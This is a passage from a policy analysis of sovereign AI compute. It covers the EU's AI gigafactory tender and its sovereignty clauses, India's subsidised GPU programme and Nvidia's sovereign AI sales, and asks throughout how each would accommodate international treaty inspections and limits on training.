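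The Union and the states would pay for computing time rather than for construction. Payments begin when the site opens and continue for five years at prices fixed in the contract. The consortium has to finance the building, the chips and the running costs itself, and can use the promised income to seek money from banks and investors. States must at least match the Union's contribution, so public spending could reach €10 billion. The Commission hopes this will attract another €20 billion in private investment. The full €30 billion would be about a twentieth of what large American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories*.

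The EU contribution also cannot exceed 17 per cent of what a consortium spends on computing equipment, which includes chips, storage, networking and essential software but not the building. The investment needed to receive the full amount is:

minimum computing investment = maximum EU contribution ÷ 0.17

Because funding is capped at 17% of spending on computing equipment, a medium project would have to spend about €2.9 billion on equipment to claim its full €500 million, and a large one about €5.9 billion to claim its full €1 billion. EuroHPC JU estimates that a gigafactory will cost at least €4–5 billion in total, so a large project at the bottom of that range could not claim the full amount. For example, ABC Color's *Portugal declara de interés estratégico la candidatura a una gigafábrica de IA* (2026) reports that Portugal's government expects its part of a project to cost about €4 billion.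 Even if all of that went on computing equipment, the cap would be €680 million.

Only the first €1 billion is firm, as Stan (2026) also notes in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*. The other €4 billion depends on the Union's 2028–2034 budget, which governments and the European Parliament have yet to agree. The Union must also set up a successor to EuroHPC JU. Once the money is available and the second phase formally begins, a consortium has 12 months to expand. If the money never comes, Europe may have seven data centres that fall well short of the official definition of a gigafactory.

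### The sovereignty clauses

EuroHPC JU defines sovereignty as the Union's ability to master key technologies and keep autonomous control and oversight of the gigafactory. It therefore wants to protect the Union's control, even when a member state would rather have control itself. Six requirements put this into practice.

The company or public body that leads each consortium, called the coordinator, must be incorporated in an EU member state and under the effective control of EU entities or citizens. A foreign investor could make a coordinator fail this test without owning a majority, because "control" also covers vetoes, special voting shares, the composition of boards, and commercial or financial links that give someone decisive influence. The contract may have to end if a company from an ineligible country later takes over. Other members can be foreign if they come from one of the more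 than 60 eligible countries and territories, which include the United States, India and the United Arab Emirates but not China or Russia. The group around Telia and Nokia, for example, includes a British cloud company, Nscale.

The coordinator or the "hosting entity", the company that hosts and operates the site, must use its own qualified staff inside the Union to run the critical hardware and software, maintain them and restore them after a failure. The consortium may not subcontract core operations to companies established outside the Union. The hosting entity must be established in a member state, but the explicit test of who controls a company applies to the coordinator. A German subsidiary of an American company might therefore qualify as host, although the clause on foreign law would count against it.

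The next requirement is exclusive EU jurisdiction. The gigafactory and its associated services must be subject to the courts and authorities of a member state, and foreign subcontractors must not compromise this.

The consortium must store and process all data for the site's core activities only on EU territory. EuroHPC JU specifies that this includes metadata, logs and telemetry. The requirement goes further than many data protection rules because it covers the machines' activity as well as their users' files. For example, it would cover an hourly record of how many chips are busy, even if the record contained no personal information.

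The site should also be immune from non-EU law that would give outsiders unauthorised access or interfere with its operation. This is hard to promise, since a European contract cannot bind a foreign court. A consortium can at most ensure that nobody subject to that court's orders holds the data or can reach it. EuroHPC JU also says that data *must* be beyond the legal reach of "ineligible" third countries, but this does not cover the United States, which is on its list of eligible countries. The broader immunity clause covers all non-EU law, including American law, but uses only the word *should*.

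Finally, the operator must screen its users. A Public Governance Body must first approve any agreement with a foreign user that might raise concerns about the Union's security, interests or autonomy. It must also approve substantial changes of ownership, and it regularly monitors what types of users the machines have.

A bid is ineligible if the site is outside the Union, the coordinator fails the control test or the planned data centre is too small. EuroHPC JU assesses data handling, operations and user screening when it scores the bids, but it says it will reject any bid that does not meet the minimum requirements. A consortium therefore cannot ignore the telemetry rule and make up the points elsewhere, though it may have some room to argue about what the rule requires.

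### The exception for large customers

A gigafactory can rent part of its capacity to "anchor customers", large buyers whose early commitments help pay for the site. EuroHPC JU gives hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, as an example. An anchor customer may control how its share of the machines is used and sell services from it to its own customers. The conditions on sovereignty and data residency do not apply to those services.

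If an American cloud company rented 30,000 of the 75,000 H100-equivalents at a site in Finland, it could run its own software on them and process its customers' data outside Europe. The Finnish operator would still have to stop data from leaking between this part of the site and the rest. It would also have to screen the American company's users, because EuroHPC JU says screening applies to the whole facility without exception.

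Consortia have good reason to use the exception. The Union and the states together would normally cover at most about a third of the computing investment, and other customers have to pay for the rest. Financial feasibility also counts for 40 per cent of a bid's quality score. A signed contract with Microsoft would reassure a bank more than letters from 50 European start-ups that might need computing time in 2029.

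EuroHPC JU expects this dependence to decline. Bidders must explain how they will broaden their customer base, and they should have European-controlled cloud and AI software in use within four years of opening. EuroHPC JU also encourages European chips but does not require them. But a gigafactory may be least under European control in its first years, and its official number of H100-equivalents could include many that an American company controls. A ministry can keep sensitive files off those machines, but the Union could not count on using them in a dispute with Washington.

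The exception also affects international monitoring. The site's operator can measure the power going to those 30,000 chips and the volume of traffic on their network, but the cloud company may be the only one that knows which jobs the chips are running. Inspectors would need both to cooperate, and the cloud company might have to ask its own government first.

### What an international inspector could do

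EuroHPC JU wrote these clauses to deal with foreign courts, governments and customers. Whether the clauses would keep out inspectors sent under an AI treaty depends on how they are interpreted.

Declaring these sites should be easy. Each will be more than 1,500 times larger than the 16-chip threshold in MIRI's proposal. The minimum number of chips is already public, and the locations will be. EuroHPC JU must also accept a technical audit before a site enters service and another after it expands. A government could pass the results to an international body without revealing what users do. More detailed declarations, such as monthly reports of which projects used the machines, might conflict with a requirement to keep data on activities and reporting away from entities in ineligible countries. If China belonged to the body, somebody would have to decide whether sending the body a report counted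 as giving that report to China.

The numbers would need some translation. Epoch AI's H100-equivalent is based only on 8-bit operations. For chips not on its predefined list, EuroHPC JU calculates a separate score for each number format the chip can use:

score = 1 ÷ (1 ÷ (I × BW ÷ f) + 1 ÷ C)

C is the number of operations per second that the chip can sustain in that format, and BW is the number of bytes per second it can read from memory. I is a number of operations per byte set for each format, and f is a constant, 0.001. A chip with fast arithmetic but slow memory therefore scores lower than it would on arithmetic speed alone. EuroHPC JU then takes a weighted sum of the scores and divides it by the H100's score of 501.08. The weights are 37.5 per cent for 8-bit formats, 35 per cent for 16-bit formats, 22.5 per cent for 4-bit formats and 5 per cent for 32-bit arithmetic.

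The difference between the two counts can be large, because newer chips can score in 4-bit formats and the H100 cannot. For example, a chip might have twice the H100's memory speed and twice its arithmetic speed in every format the H100 supports, plus one 4-bit format that runs at twice the chip's own 8-bit speed. It would count as 2 H100-equivalents by Epoch's method and about 2.8 by EuroHPC JU's. A gigafactory that just met the 75,000 minimum with such chips would have about 53,000 H100-equivalents by Epoch's method. A treaty that used H100-equivalents would have to specify the formula, or two states could declare different numbers for identical sites.

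The clauses are a real obstacle to monitoring, though less for visits than for data. An inspector from an international organisation is probably not a "third-country entity", because the rules on who may bid list international organisations separately from companies established in third countries, which suggests that EuroHPC JU treats the two differently. EuroHPC JU also objects to *unauthorised* access, and someone who enters under a treaty that the Union has approved, with a permit from the host state, is authorised. The Chinese government auditors that Plan A proposes would be in a weaker position, because they would represent an ineligible third country. A Chinese citizen on the staff of an international agency falls somewhere between, and the treaty would need to specify whether states could refuse inspectors by nationality.

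Telemetry is a bigger problem, because a continuous feed of job logs from a gigafactory to an agency in Geneva would break the rule that the operator must store and process such data only on EU territory. An agency in Vienna, where the UN's nuclear inspectors have their headquarters, could meet the location requirement. But the data must also remain under the jurisdiction of a member state, and countries normally give international organisations immunity from their courts. If Austria did so, its judges could not order the agency to hand over or delete a file.

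Inspectors could reduce the problem by examining the logs in a room at the gigafactory and taking away only a conclusion, such as "no training run above the limit". A strict reading might still treat that conclusion as derived from protected data, but it would reveal much less than the logs. Inspectors could also measure power at the grid connection outside the fence, since those readings arguably belong to the electricity network rather than to the gigafactory's core activities. The readings would show a large, steady load, but inspectors could not reliably tell whether it came from a training run or from many people using a finished model.

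EuroHPC JU allows "dual-use" work, which has both civilian and military applications, and gives defence-related research as an example. Such work requires stronger physical and digital security. It could share a building, and possibly a cluster, with a hospital's language model, although MIRI advises keeping AI chips away from military systems. A defence ministry would then have a reason to object to inspectors, even if they had come to inspect other work.

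The specifications limit this conflict by not requiring consortia to be able to handle formally classified information, which is outside the scope of the dual-use clause. A state that keeps classified work elsewhere can let inspectors into the gigafactory without risking its best-protected secrets. But the specifications do not prohibit classified work, and a later operator might add a secure hall for the armed forces. A promise to keep classified work out would make inspection much easier, and it would require little sacrifice now, before anybody has built such a hall.

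Under the present rules, the facilities must remain in a member state for the whole contract. Moving the chips to Norway would break this condition, even though Norwegian companies may join a consortium. A move from Finland to Sweden would be less of a problem for sovereignty, but the governments that promised to buy computing time might object.

Shared command conflicts with the clauses if it lets outsiders operate or stop the machines. The coordinator or the hosting entity must keep control of system administration and high-level management, and the infrastructure must be independent of third-country entities. Plan A's encrypted "continue" messages would create the kind of external dependence that EuroHPC JU wants to prevent.

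European authorities could, however, enforce a treaty limit on training without any change to the sovereignty clauses if the Union adopted it as its own law, because gigafactories must obey EU law. The obstacle would be the programme's purpose, since EuroHPC JU wants sites that can train very large models and asks consortia to make their best efforts to give public customers a single undivided block of chips for this. If each H100-equivalent performs 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, 75,000 of them would take 3.7 hours to reach the 10²⁴ operations at which MIRI's ban would apply.

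### Changing the rules

The Union could remove most of these obstacles without giving up its sovereignty requirements. International agreements that the Union concludes bind its institutions and member states and take precedence over ordinary EU regulations, including the one that governs EuroHPC JU. Such an agreement could treat treaty inspectors as authorised visitors, allow specified telemetry to leave the Union, and set rules for how the agency must protect that data. National security remains the responsibility of the member states, so their governments would also have to agree to any provisions affecting military work.

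Contracts would be harder to change once signed. They last up to six and a half years, and a consortium that had promised a bank or cloud customer complete confidentiality might ask for compensation if inspectors arrived partway through. EuroHPC JU has not signed any contracts yet, so it could still avoid this by adding a short clause: "The operator shall admit inspectors under any international agreement to which the Union is a party." However, changing the terms while bidders are finishing their proposals could cause another delay.

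The second phase offers a better opportunity to secure inspection access, because EuroHPC JU will spend the additional €4 billion through new contracts and could make access a condition. A consortium waiting for up to €800 million from the Union, and at least as much from states, would find it hard to refuse. This would work only for sites that want to expand with public money, but those sites are the most likely to train large models for European governments.

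### Eighteen states, seven sites

The gigafactory programme is a way of pooling compute. Eighteen member states have signed an agreement with EuroHPC JU to buy computing time jointly, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* lists ten of them as participating countries and the other eight, including Ireland, Hungary and Croatia, as contributing countries. The ten participating countries are the same ten that had possible sites in 2025.

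States that do not host a gigafactory may buy computing time at one. A Latvian ministry that ran its models in Finland, for example, would be hosting part of Latvia's compute abroad. EuroHPC JU does not consider this a loss of sovereignty, because both countries are in the Union. Governments that insist on "sovereign" machines can therefore accept having them in another country when they trust its legal system.

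A project can also span several countries. The group around Telia and Nokia plans to connect facilities in Oulu in Finland, near Tallinn in Estonia, in Valmiera in Latvia and somewhere in Sweden. At least one site in such a project must reach the full-scale minimum of 75,000 H100-equivalents, and each country can have only one eligible site. States can combine their contributions. For a large project's first phase, for example, one might pay €120 million and another €80 million. If a project has 40,000 H100-equivalents in one country and 10,000 in another, the first site receives €160 million of the Union's €200 million and the second receives €40 million.

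This kind of sharing is easier than a joint project between the United States and China, partly because the members already share courts, data protection law and a regulator for the purchase. If a Finnish operator failed to deliver the promised hours, a Latvian ministry could rely on a contract that the Finnish government cannot cancel at will. Each state also knows what it is getting for its money, because it buys hours on a machine and does not have to agree with 17 other governments about which model to build. None of them has to give up a national data centre in exchange.

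Private companies operate the gigafactories' machines. The Public Governance Body oversees ownership and sensitive users but does not decide what the machines do each day. The arrangement is closer to a group of customers negotiating together than to a shared site. The Oxford blueprint would require more of its members, because to build one frontier model they would have to agree on how to use most of the machines at the same time.

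Even within the Union, governments care where gigafactories are built. Ten countries have offered to host, but there are only seven projects. According to EuroHPC JU's answers to bidders, a state must commit to supporting a gigafactory on its own territory before a site there can compete. Agence Europe reports that France has promised to buy €100 million worth of computing capacity, but only from a project on French soil.

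Under the scoring rules, a bid can gain points for potential impact by showing that research centres and companies in several countries would benefit. But when EuroHPC JU scores a project's scale, it counts only sites that reach full gigafactory size. In its example, a project has sites with 100,000, 150,000 and 20,000 chips, and the 20,000-chip site adds nothing to the total. A small site in Estonia might help the bid politically and provide a backup, but putting the same chips in Finland would give the bid a higher score for scale.

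Location has limited cooperation between Spain and Portugal. The two countries agreed in March 2026 to study a joint bid on equal terms, and Portugal announced in June that it would take part in one. ECO reports that the governments were still negotiating the bid's form in late November. By then Portugal had reserved a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes for its own site. In July it had also authorised up to €200 million for computing time, but only at a facility in Portugal that receives European funding. Its government argues that the site would keep the processing of the state's most sensitive data under national control, ABC Color reports. A data centre in Spain could meet every sovereignty requirement in the tender without giving Portugal that control.

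## The IndiaAI Mission

India, like the European Union, pays for computing time on machines that private companies own. Its scheme is much smaller than the gigafactories, but it is already running. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about 104 billion rupees, or a little over $1 billion). Companies buy the chips and keep them in their own data centres. Start-ups, universities and public bodies apply to use them through a government website, and the state pays part of the rental fee.

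Compute gets 44 per cent of the budget, according to the breakdown in Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*. Foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build other products, get ₹1,971 crore, while datasets get ₹200 crore and AI safety gets ₹20 crore. The Mission has been slow to spend its budget. It spent ₹19 crore in its first financial year. The government then cut the second year's allocation from ₹2,000 crore to ₹800 crore and allotted ₹1,000 crore for the third. Even if the Mission spends all of that, it will have used less than a fifth of its budget in three of its five years.

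### What a training run costs

Providers bid an hourly price for each type of GPU (graphics processing unit, the most common kind of AI chip). Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average of the lowest bids at about ₹115 per GPU-hour and the lowest H100 bid at around ₹140. Users pay less than providers bid. The government advertises a rate of ₹65, but this is an average across chip types, as siliconindia's *IndiaAI Mission Powers Ahead with Subsidised GPUs, Indigenous Models & Skill Push* notes, and the best chips cost more.

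The largest grant reported so far shows how the bill divides. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received 4,096 H100s from the data centre company Yotta. The Indian Express' *India should stop counting its AI chips and start asking for results* says it had them for six months:

4,096 chips × 24 hours × 180 days = 17.7 million GPU-hours

17.7 million GPU-hours × ₹140 = about ₹248 crore

This is very close to the project cost of ₹246.71 crore in Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*, which gives the state's share as ₹98.68 crore, or 40 per cent. The state therefore pays about ₹56 per chip-hour and Sarvam about ₹84. Sarvam pays ₹148 crore in total, roughly $16 million.

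Outlook Business also cites a report that companies developing foundation models get free compute, but this doesn't fit its own figures for Sarvam. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said in November 2026 that the discount was 40 per cent, so the lower figure is probably right.

Planning is harder for smaller users. The journalist Akshita Singh reports in *India's AI compute race* (2026) that officials judge applications by eligibility, hours requested and subsidy needed, and review large requests further. One consultant told her that leases for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) are limited to seven days. A start-up with a nine-day run would need a second lease.

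Providers, by contrast, have too few customers for their chips. In its latest round, for 10,000 GPUs, the government therefore plans to buy five years of computing time from the winning bidders and allocate it as applications arrive. Buying every hour at the average price of ₹115 would cost about ₹5,000 crore, more than the Mission's entire compute budget, so the government would have to pay less per hour, buy fewer hours or find more money. The plan would also shift the risk of idle machines from the companies to the state.

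### How many chips there are

Indian officials often report chips as capacity before they are installed. "Approved" chips are those in bids the government has accepted. "Onboarded" chips are those providers have committed to the scheme, though officials use the word loosely. Installed chips are in a rack and ready to use. On 30 May 2025 the ministry announced that national capacity had passed 34,000 GPUs, in Digital India's *India’s Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025). About 17,300 were installed as of a review meeting on 16 June, according to Outlook Business. Two of the ten providers chosen in the first round, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet deployed theirs and said they had until August.

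By March 2026, the official count was 38,231 GPUs onboarded. In February, the minister in charge, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised another 20,000 "in the coming weeks", according to the Press Information Bureau's *India’s AI Moment* (2026). Abhishek Singh, the Mission's chief executive, then spoke of around 62,000 in Convergence Now's *MeitY’s Abhishek Singh*. He added that India would need 100,000 to 200,000 once 100 to 200 million people used AI services, and some reports have since treated 200,000 as the target.

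The latest official figure is lower than his 62,000. Financial Express' *India’s AI debate is stuck on data centres* cites a government release that puts the shared capacity at more than 45,000 GPUs by June 2026. In July the Mission's website still listed about 38,000, according to Outlook Respawn's *India GPU rental market grows as AI compute access lags* (2026). His figure may include chips that the government had approved but providers had not yet delivered.

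Most of these chips seem to be little used. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that the government had sanctioned 9.3 million GPU-hours by August, enough to run 38,000 chips for ten days. That total must leave something out, since Sarvam's grant alone appears to be almost twice as large, but even the two combined would run the chips for only a month. Financial Express quotes an estimate by the research firm Rhodium Group that nearly 80 per cent of the GPUs sit unused, but CFOtech India reports that the Mission has allocated more than 22,000 of its 38,000. Both figures could be right, because users can leave allocated chips idle.

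If the Mission's 45,000 chips average about one H100-equivalent each, they make up roughly 0.2 per cent of the world's stock in May 2026. A medium-sized European gigafactory would have to be bigger than the whole Mission.

### Why India wants them

S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at the technology ministry, speaks of preserving India's "strategic autonomy". In Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*, he warns that foreign proprietary models may send Indian data abroad and be trained on it. He also wants models that suit Indian languages and culture. The government also argues that most Indian researchers and start-ups could not afford AI computing hardware at international rates.

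The chips still come from abroad. Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country". It does not name the country, but Taiwan fits the description. Krishnan told NDTV, in *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI*, that the Mission never relied only on Nvidia and also uses chips from Google and AMD. All three companies are American, so using several suppliers protects India if one fails but not if the US government restricts them all, which Krishnan thinks is unlikely.

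The government has ordered its own system for a state data centre in Delhi, with a capacity of about 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second). That equals around 550 H100s if the figure refers to 8-bit arithmetic, or 1,100 if it refers to 16-bit. The state would both run and use the system, an arrangement no private provider can offer it. But the cluster would be at most about a quarter the size of Sarvam's.

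The Mission has selected 20 proposals for foundation models, and the developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and is working on one with a trillion. BharatGen, a group led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, has released multilingual models, and Gnani.AI has a model that turns speech directly into speech. In autumn 2026 the ministry presented EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model from Soket AI that works in more than 100 human and programming languages and can run without an internet connection.

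Critics doubt that more chips would close the gap with the leading laboratories. The Indian Express compares Sarvam with China's DeepSeek, which used 2.8 million chip-hours to train its V3 model. Sarvam had about six times as many hours available and, the article argues, still finished well behind the best. The ratio exaggerates the difference, because Sarvam trained several models and may not have used its full allocation, but the comparison still makes it hard to blame a shortage of chips.

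Omprakash Subbarao, who runs a research arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Akshita Singh that India lacks good training data in its own languages and researchers who can design new models. He also complained that many of the available GPUs are better suited to running models than training them, and that an earlier national system had suffered outages. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India’s AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that the market will make computing cheaper without Indian subsidies, whereas nobody else will collect Indian-language data. This is a good argument about economic policy, but it is less persuasive to a government worried about being cut off, because lower prices don't help a country that cannot buy chips.

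### Host and guest

India pays to keep its own computing at home, and it also offers foreign companies incentives to bring theirs. Its 2026 budget introduced a tax holiday until 2047 for foreign cloud companies that use approved Indian data centres to serve customers around the world, according to Mint's *The great compute buildout*. Systemiq's *Scaling Indias Data Centre Ecosystem* (2026) notes that India has no binding national policy on data centres and that state governments have led with their own incentives. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Democratising AI in India* (2026), Google is building a $15 billion AI site in Visakhapatnam and Amazon is investing $8.3 billion in Maharashtra. Each of these investments is several times the cost of the IndiaAI Mission.

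Officials told Business Standard that the government is likely to encourage providers to sell time on the Mission's chips to anyone in the world, at commercial rates, until Indian demand picks up. The government justifies the Mission by strategic autonomy, but the programme would then depend on foreign customers to stay profitable.

Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, finds that India's domestic demand lags far behind the building boom. In a passage quoted by Financial Express, it adds that most business computing from India runs on global clouds abroad. The big Indian IT firms prefer those clouds because they work under many countries' rules, and start-ups find them easier to use. The government has not tried to move all this work to India, although Mint reports that the central bank requires financial data to stay in the country.

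India therefore objects to depending on a foreign host for data and models that the state considers important, but it accepts foreign hosting for ordinary business. The nationality of the technology matters less. *Sarvam hosting China AI models doesn't violate India AI Mission* (Aryan, 2026) reports that when Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models on machines in India, Krishnan defended it because the models are open and the service runs from India.

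India applies the same logic to a planned supercomputer, accepting an Emirati builder and American chips provided that Indian law governs the machine. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, is to build the 8-exaflop system in India with the American chipmaker Cerebras and an Indian public research centre. The National's *Abu Dhabi's G42 and MBZUAI join US firm Cerebras* (2026) reports that the system will operate under "India-defined governance frameworks" and that all its data will stay in India.

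This would make India eager to host a shared international site, but its neutrality between the United States and China is doubtful. Rhodium argues that a country that houses foreign compute and deploys foreign models cannot stay neutral under present conditions. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains, during its own AI summit in February 2026, and it has used national security powers against Chinese technology firms. Chinese developers may want to rent spare Indian machines, as Rhodium expects, but willingness to rent a cluster for a month does not imply willingness to keep a strategic reserve of chips in India.

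Local politics is also a risk for foreign organisations that place compute in India. State governments offered incentives in return for jobs, but data centres will not create many. Rhodium thinks the states may try to change the terms as disputes over land, water and power grow.

### Inspectors in some reactors

India has already had to decide whether to allow international inspections of its nuclear programme, which it regarded as essential to its independence. It never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which all but five states give up nuclear weapons, and it tested a nuclear device in 1974. Supplier countries then made it increasingly hard for India to buy reactors and uranium. To ease these restrictions, India and the United States agreed in 2005 that India would separate its civil nuclear facilities from its military ones and open the civil ones to inspectors from the UN's International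 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

The separation plan of 2006 covered 22 power reactors that were operating or under construction. India agreed to open 14 of them to inspection by 2014 and excluded the other eight, along with its fast breeder reactors, which can produce large amounts of plutonium. It also kept the right to decide whether any future reactor was civil or military. The IAEA's board approved the safeguards agreement in August 2008. A month later the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their export rules, exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with countries that do not accept inspection of all their nuclear facilities. The deal was controversial in India, where the government had to survive a confidence vote over it.

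India thus admitted inspectors when it could choose which buildings they inspected and received nuclear fuel in return. In a similar bargain over AI, India could list its civil data centres and open them to inspectors, and supplier countries would guarantee chips. The Mission's machines would suit such a list, because most of their known users are start-ups and universities with little military work to hide.

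The bargain would be much less useful for enforcing a limit on training. The 2008 agreement did not have to rule out an Indian weapons programme, which everybody knew existed, but an AI limit fails if one unlisted building holds enough chips for a forbidden run. Critics of the nuclear deal also complained that imported uranium for the civil reactors would free India's own uranium for bombs, and imported chips could likewise free other chips for the armed forces. Civil and military AI would also be harder to keep separate, because an engineer can copy a trained model to a military server over a cable, whereas moving plutonium out of an inspected plant takes guarded vehicles.

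India did not accept even limited international inspection of eight of its nuclear reactors, so it might also refuse any check on its military data centres.

### What India could agree to

The Mission would make a declaration easy to begin. The government knows which company supplies which chips, and its website records who received them and for how long. Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity* already lists the six cities that house the chips as Mumbai, Navi Mumbai, Hyderabad, Bengaluru, Noida and Jamnagar. Officials would first have to settle on a single count of installed chips. They would also need to include chips outside the Mission. Sarvam says it runs its commercial services on chips it bought with private money, and the foreign cloud companies' sites are far larger. India would need a new legal duty to report all of these.

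Inspectors could also compare the same records with Yotta's electricity use. Sarvam's 4,096 chips would draw about 5.2 megawatts at full load, based on server figures from Syed and colleagues. If Yotta's meter showed twice that on a day when the records listed no other large job, an inspector would have reason to ask why. Users might accept this check more readily than an inspection of their job logs, because it reveals very little about a start-up's model. It would work less well in a building where Yotta also had private customers, because their power use would appear on the same meter.

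Relocating the chips would be difficult because the government does not own them. It has bought hours of computing on chips that belong to 14 or 15 companies with their own investors and customers. At $25,000 each, buying 45,000 chips would cost about $1.1 billion, roughly the Mission's whole budget, before compensating anyone for lost business. The government could instead spend the subsidy on computing hours abroad, which would be simple to arrange but would defeat the purpose of the programme. Gathering the chips into fewer sites within India would be far less objectionable, and the companies already keep them in commercial data centres.

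Shared command would interfere with what India is building now. A standard estimate of the arithmetic in a training run is:

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

Soket AI trained EKA-1, a model with 26 billion parameters, on 7.5 trillion tokens (fragments of words). If the model uses all its parameters for every token, the training took about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, just over the level at which MIRI's agreement would ban training altogether. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model would probably go far beyond that level. Officials in Delhi already decide who gets a large block of subsidised chips, but under the agreement they would give foreign officials a veto over the models they present as proof of India's independence.

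India's public position on AI governance is consistent with this. The country hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi from 16 to 20 February 2026 and, with Egypt and Kenya, led a working group on access to AI resources. According to the Press Information Bureau, the group's aims include treating those resources as global public goods and cooperating to build "distributed AI infrastructure". Another group, on safe and trusted AI, worked on compatible national rules and stronger domestic oversight. Neither set of aims mentions foreign inspections or limits on training.

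A single international site in Geneva would be hard to reconcile with distributed infrastructure, unless there were another in Hyderabad. The Indian government would more easily accept limits enforced by its own regulators, but other states would have to trust those regulators. India has not yet published its consultation paper on AI regulation, which Krishnan described in late November as nearly finished. The Mission has budgeted ₹20 crore over five years for safe and trusted AI, about a twelfth of the cost of Sarvam's chips.

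## Chipmakers' sales of sovereign AI to governments

Europe and India will probably fill their sovereign data centres mostly with American chips. Nvidia, the largest seller of these chips, has been urging governments to build such data centres since 2023 and has a direct interest in whether states keep their compute at home or share it.

### Nvidia's argument

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued at the World Governments Summit in Dubai in February 2024 that "every country needs to own the production of their own intelligence." He reasoned that a country's data records its language, history and common sense, and that the country owns this data and should not leave it to others to turn into AI. To do that itself, a country needs what Nvidia calls an AI factory, a data centre full of AI chips.

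A country that wants its own AI model does not need its own data centre, because it can train the model on rented machines. AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, trained the first of its SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages on chips rented from Amazon, and it still decided what went into the models. A domestic data centre is more useful to a government that fears its provider might stop renting to it.

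Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has made a more modest claim. "Every country will build and operate some parts of its AI infrastructure," she told investors on NVIDIA's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), and she compared this with electricity and the internet. (Kress also became interim chief executive when Huang resigned in November 2026, as SiliconANGLE's *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* (2026) reports.)

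The comparison with electricity supports sharing compute at least as well as it supports self-sufficiency. Luxembourg imports most of its electricity from its neighbours. In February 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania disconnected from the grid they shared with Russia and joined the continental European one.

Nvidia was already using the term "sovereign AI" with investors in November 2023, when Kress described national spending on compute as a multi-billion-dollar opportunity. A month earlier, the United States had tightened its limits on chip exports to China and some other countries. These countries had provided 20 to 25 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the company had good reason to look for new customers.

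### What Nvidia counts as sovereign

Nvidia's sovereign AI business more than tripled in the financial year that ended on 25 January 2026, to over $30 billion, Kress said on the February call. NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion for the same year, so sovereign customers provided about 15 per cent of it, up from roughly 9 per cent the year before.

It is unclear which customers this includes. Kress said the growth came mainly from customers "based in" Canada, France, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom, but a company based in one country can keep its chips in another. The cloud company Nebius, for example, is based in Amsterdam but agreed in 2025 to supply Microsoft with computing from a data centre in New Jersey. If Nvidia counts Nebius as a Dutch sovereign customer, its figure includes machines in the United States that serve an American company. Sales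 to Singapore are hard to interpret for a different reason, because the country has absorbed some of the chip demand that used to go to China.

In August 2025, halfway through the financial year, Kress expected sovereign revenue of just over $20 billion, about $10 billion less than the eventual total. New orders could explain the difference, but a broader definition of sovereign revenue could also account for part of it.

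PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that sovereign revenue "more than tripled" in the results for the quarter to 25 October 2026, but gives neither an amount nor the period of comparison. NVIDIA reported that its total data-centre revenue grew by 110 per cent over the year, to $107.6 billion for the quarter. If sovereign revenue tripled over the same period, its share of that total grew by a factor of at least 1.4 (3 ÷ 2.1). It would then have risen from last year's 15 per cent to about 22 per cent, or roughly $23 billion for the quarter.

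Outsiders cannot check Nvidia's sovereign AI sales against its accounts. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* divides the quarter's data-centre revenue into $60.1 billion from hyperscalers and $47.5 billion from AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses. Sovereign sales could fall into either group, depending on whether a government rents from Amazon or from a local company.

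Kress also expects countries eventually to spend on AI in proportion to their GDP. The United States produces about 26 per cent of the world's output and China about 17 per cent, which would leave 57 per cent of AI spending to other countries. Those countries now have about 18 per cent of the compute supplied since 2022. If Kress is right and they spend the money at home, an agreement between the United States and China would cover much less of the world's compute than it would today.

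### South Korea's 260,000 chips

At the end of October 2025, during the Asia-Pacific summit in Gyeongju, Nvidia announced that South Korea would receive more than 260,000 of its GPUs over several years. Nvidia's announcement divided them among five buyers:

| Buyer | GPUs | Main use |
|---|---|---|
| Science ministry | Up to 50,000 | Researchers, start-ups and national AI models |
| Samsung | About 50,000 | Designing and making chips |
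| SK Group | About 50,000 | Chip manufacturing and cloud services |
| Hyundai Motor Group | About 50,000 | Self-driving cars, robots and factories |
| Naver Cloud | About 60,000 | Cloud services and AI models |

If all the chips were Nvidia B200s, each of which performs about 2.3 times as many 8-bit operations as an H100, they would equal about 590,000 H100s, close to the minimum of 600,000 for all seven European gigafactories at full size.

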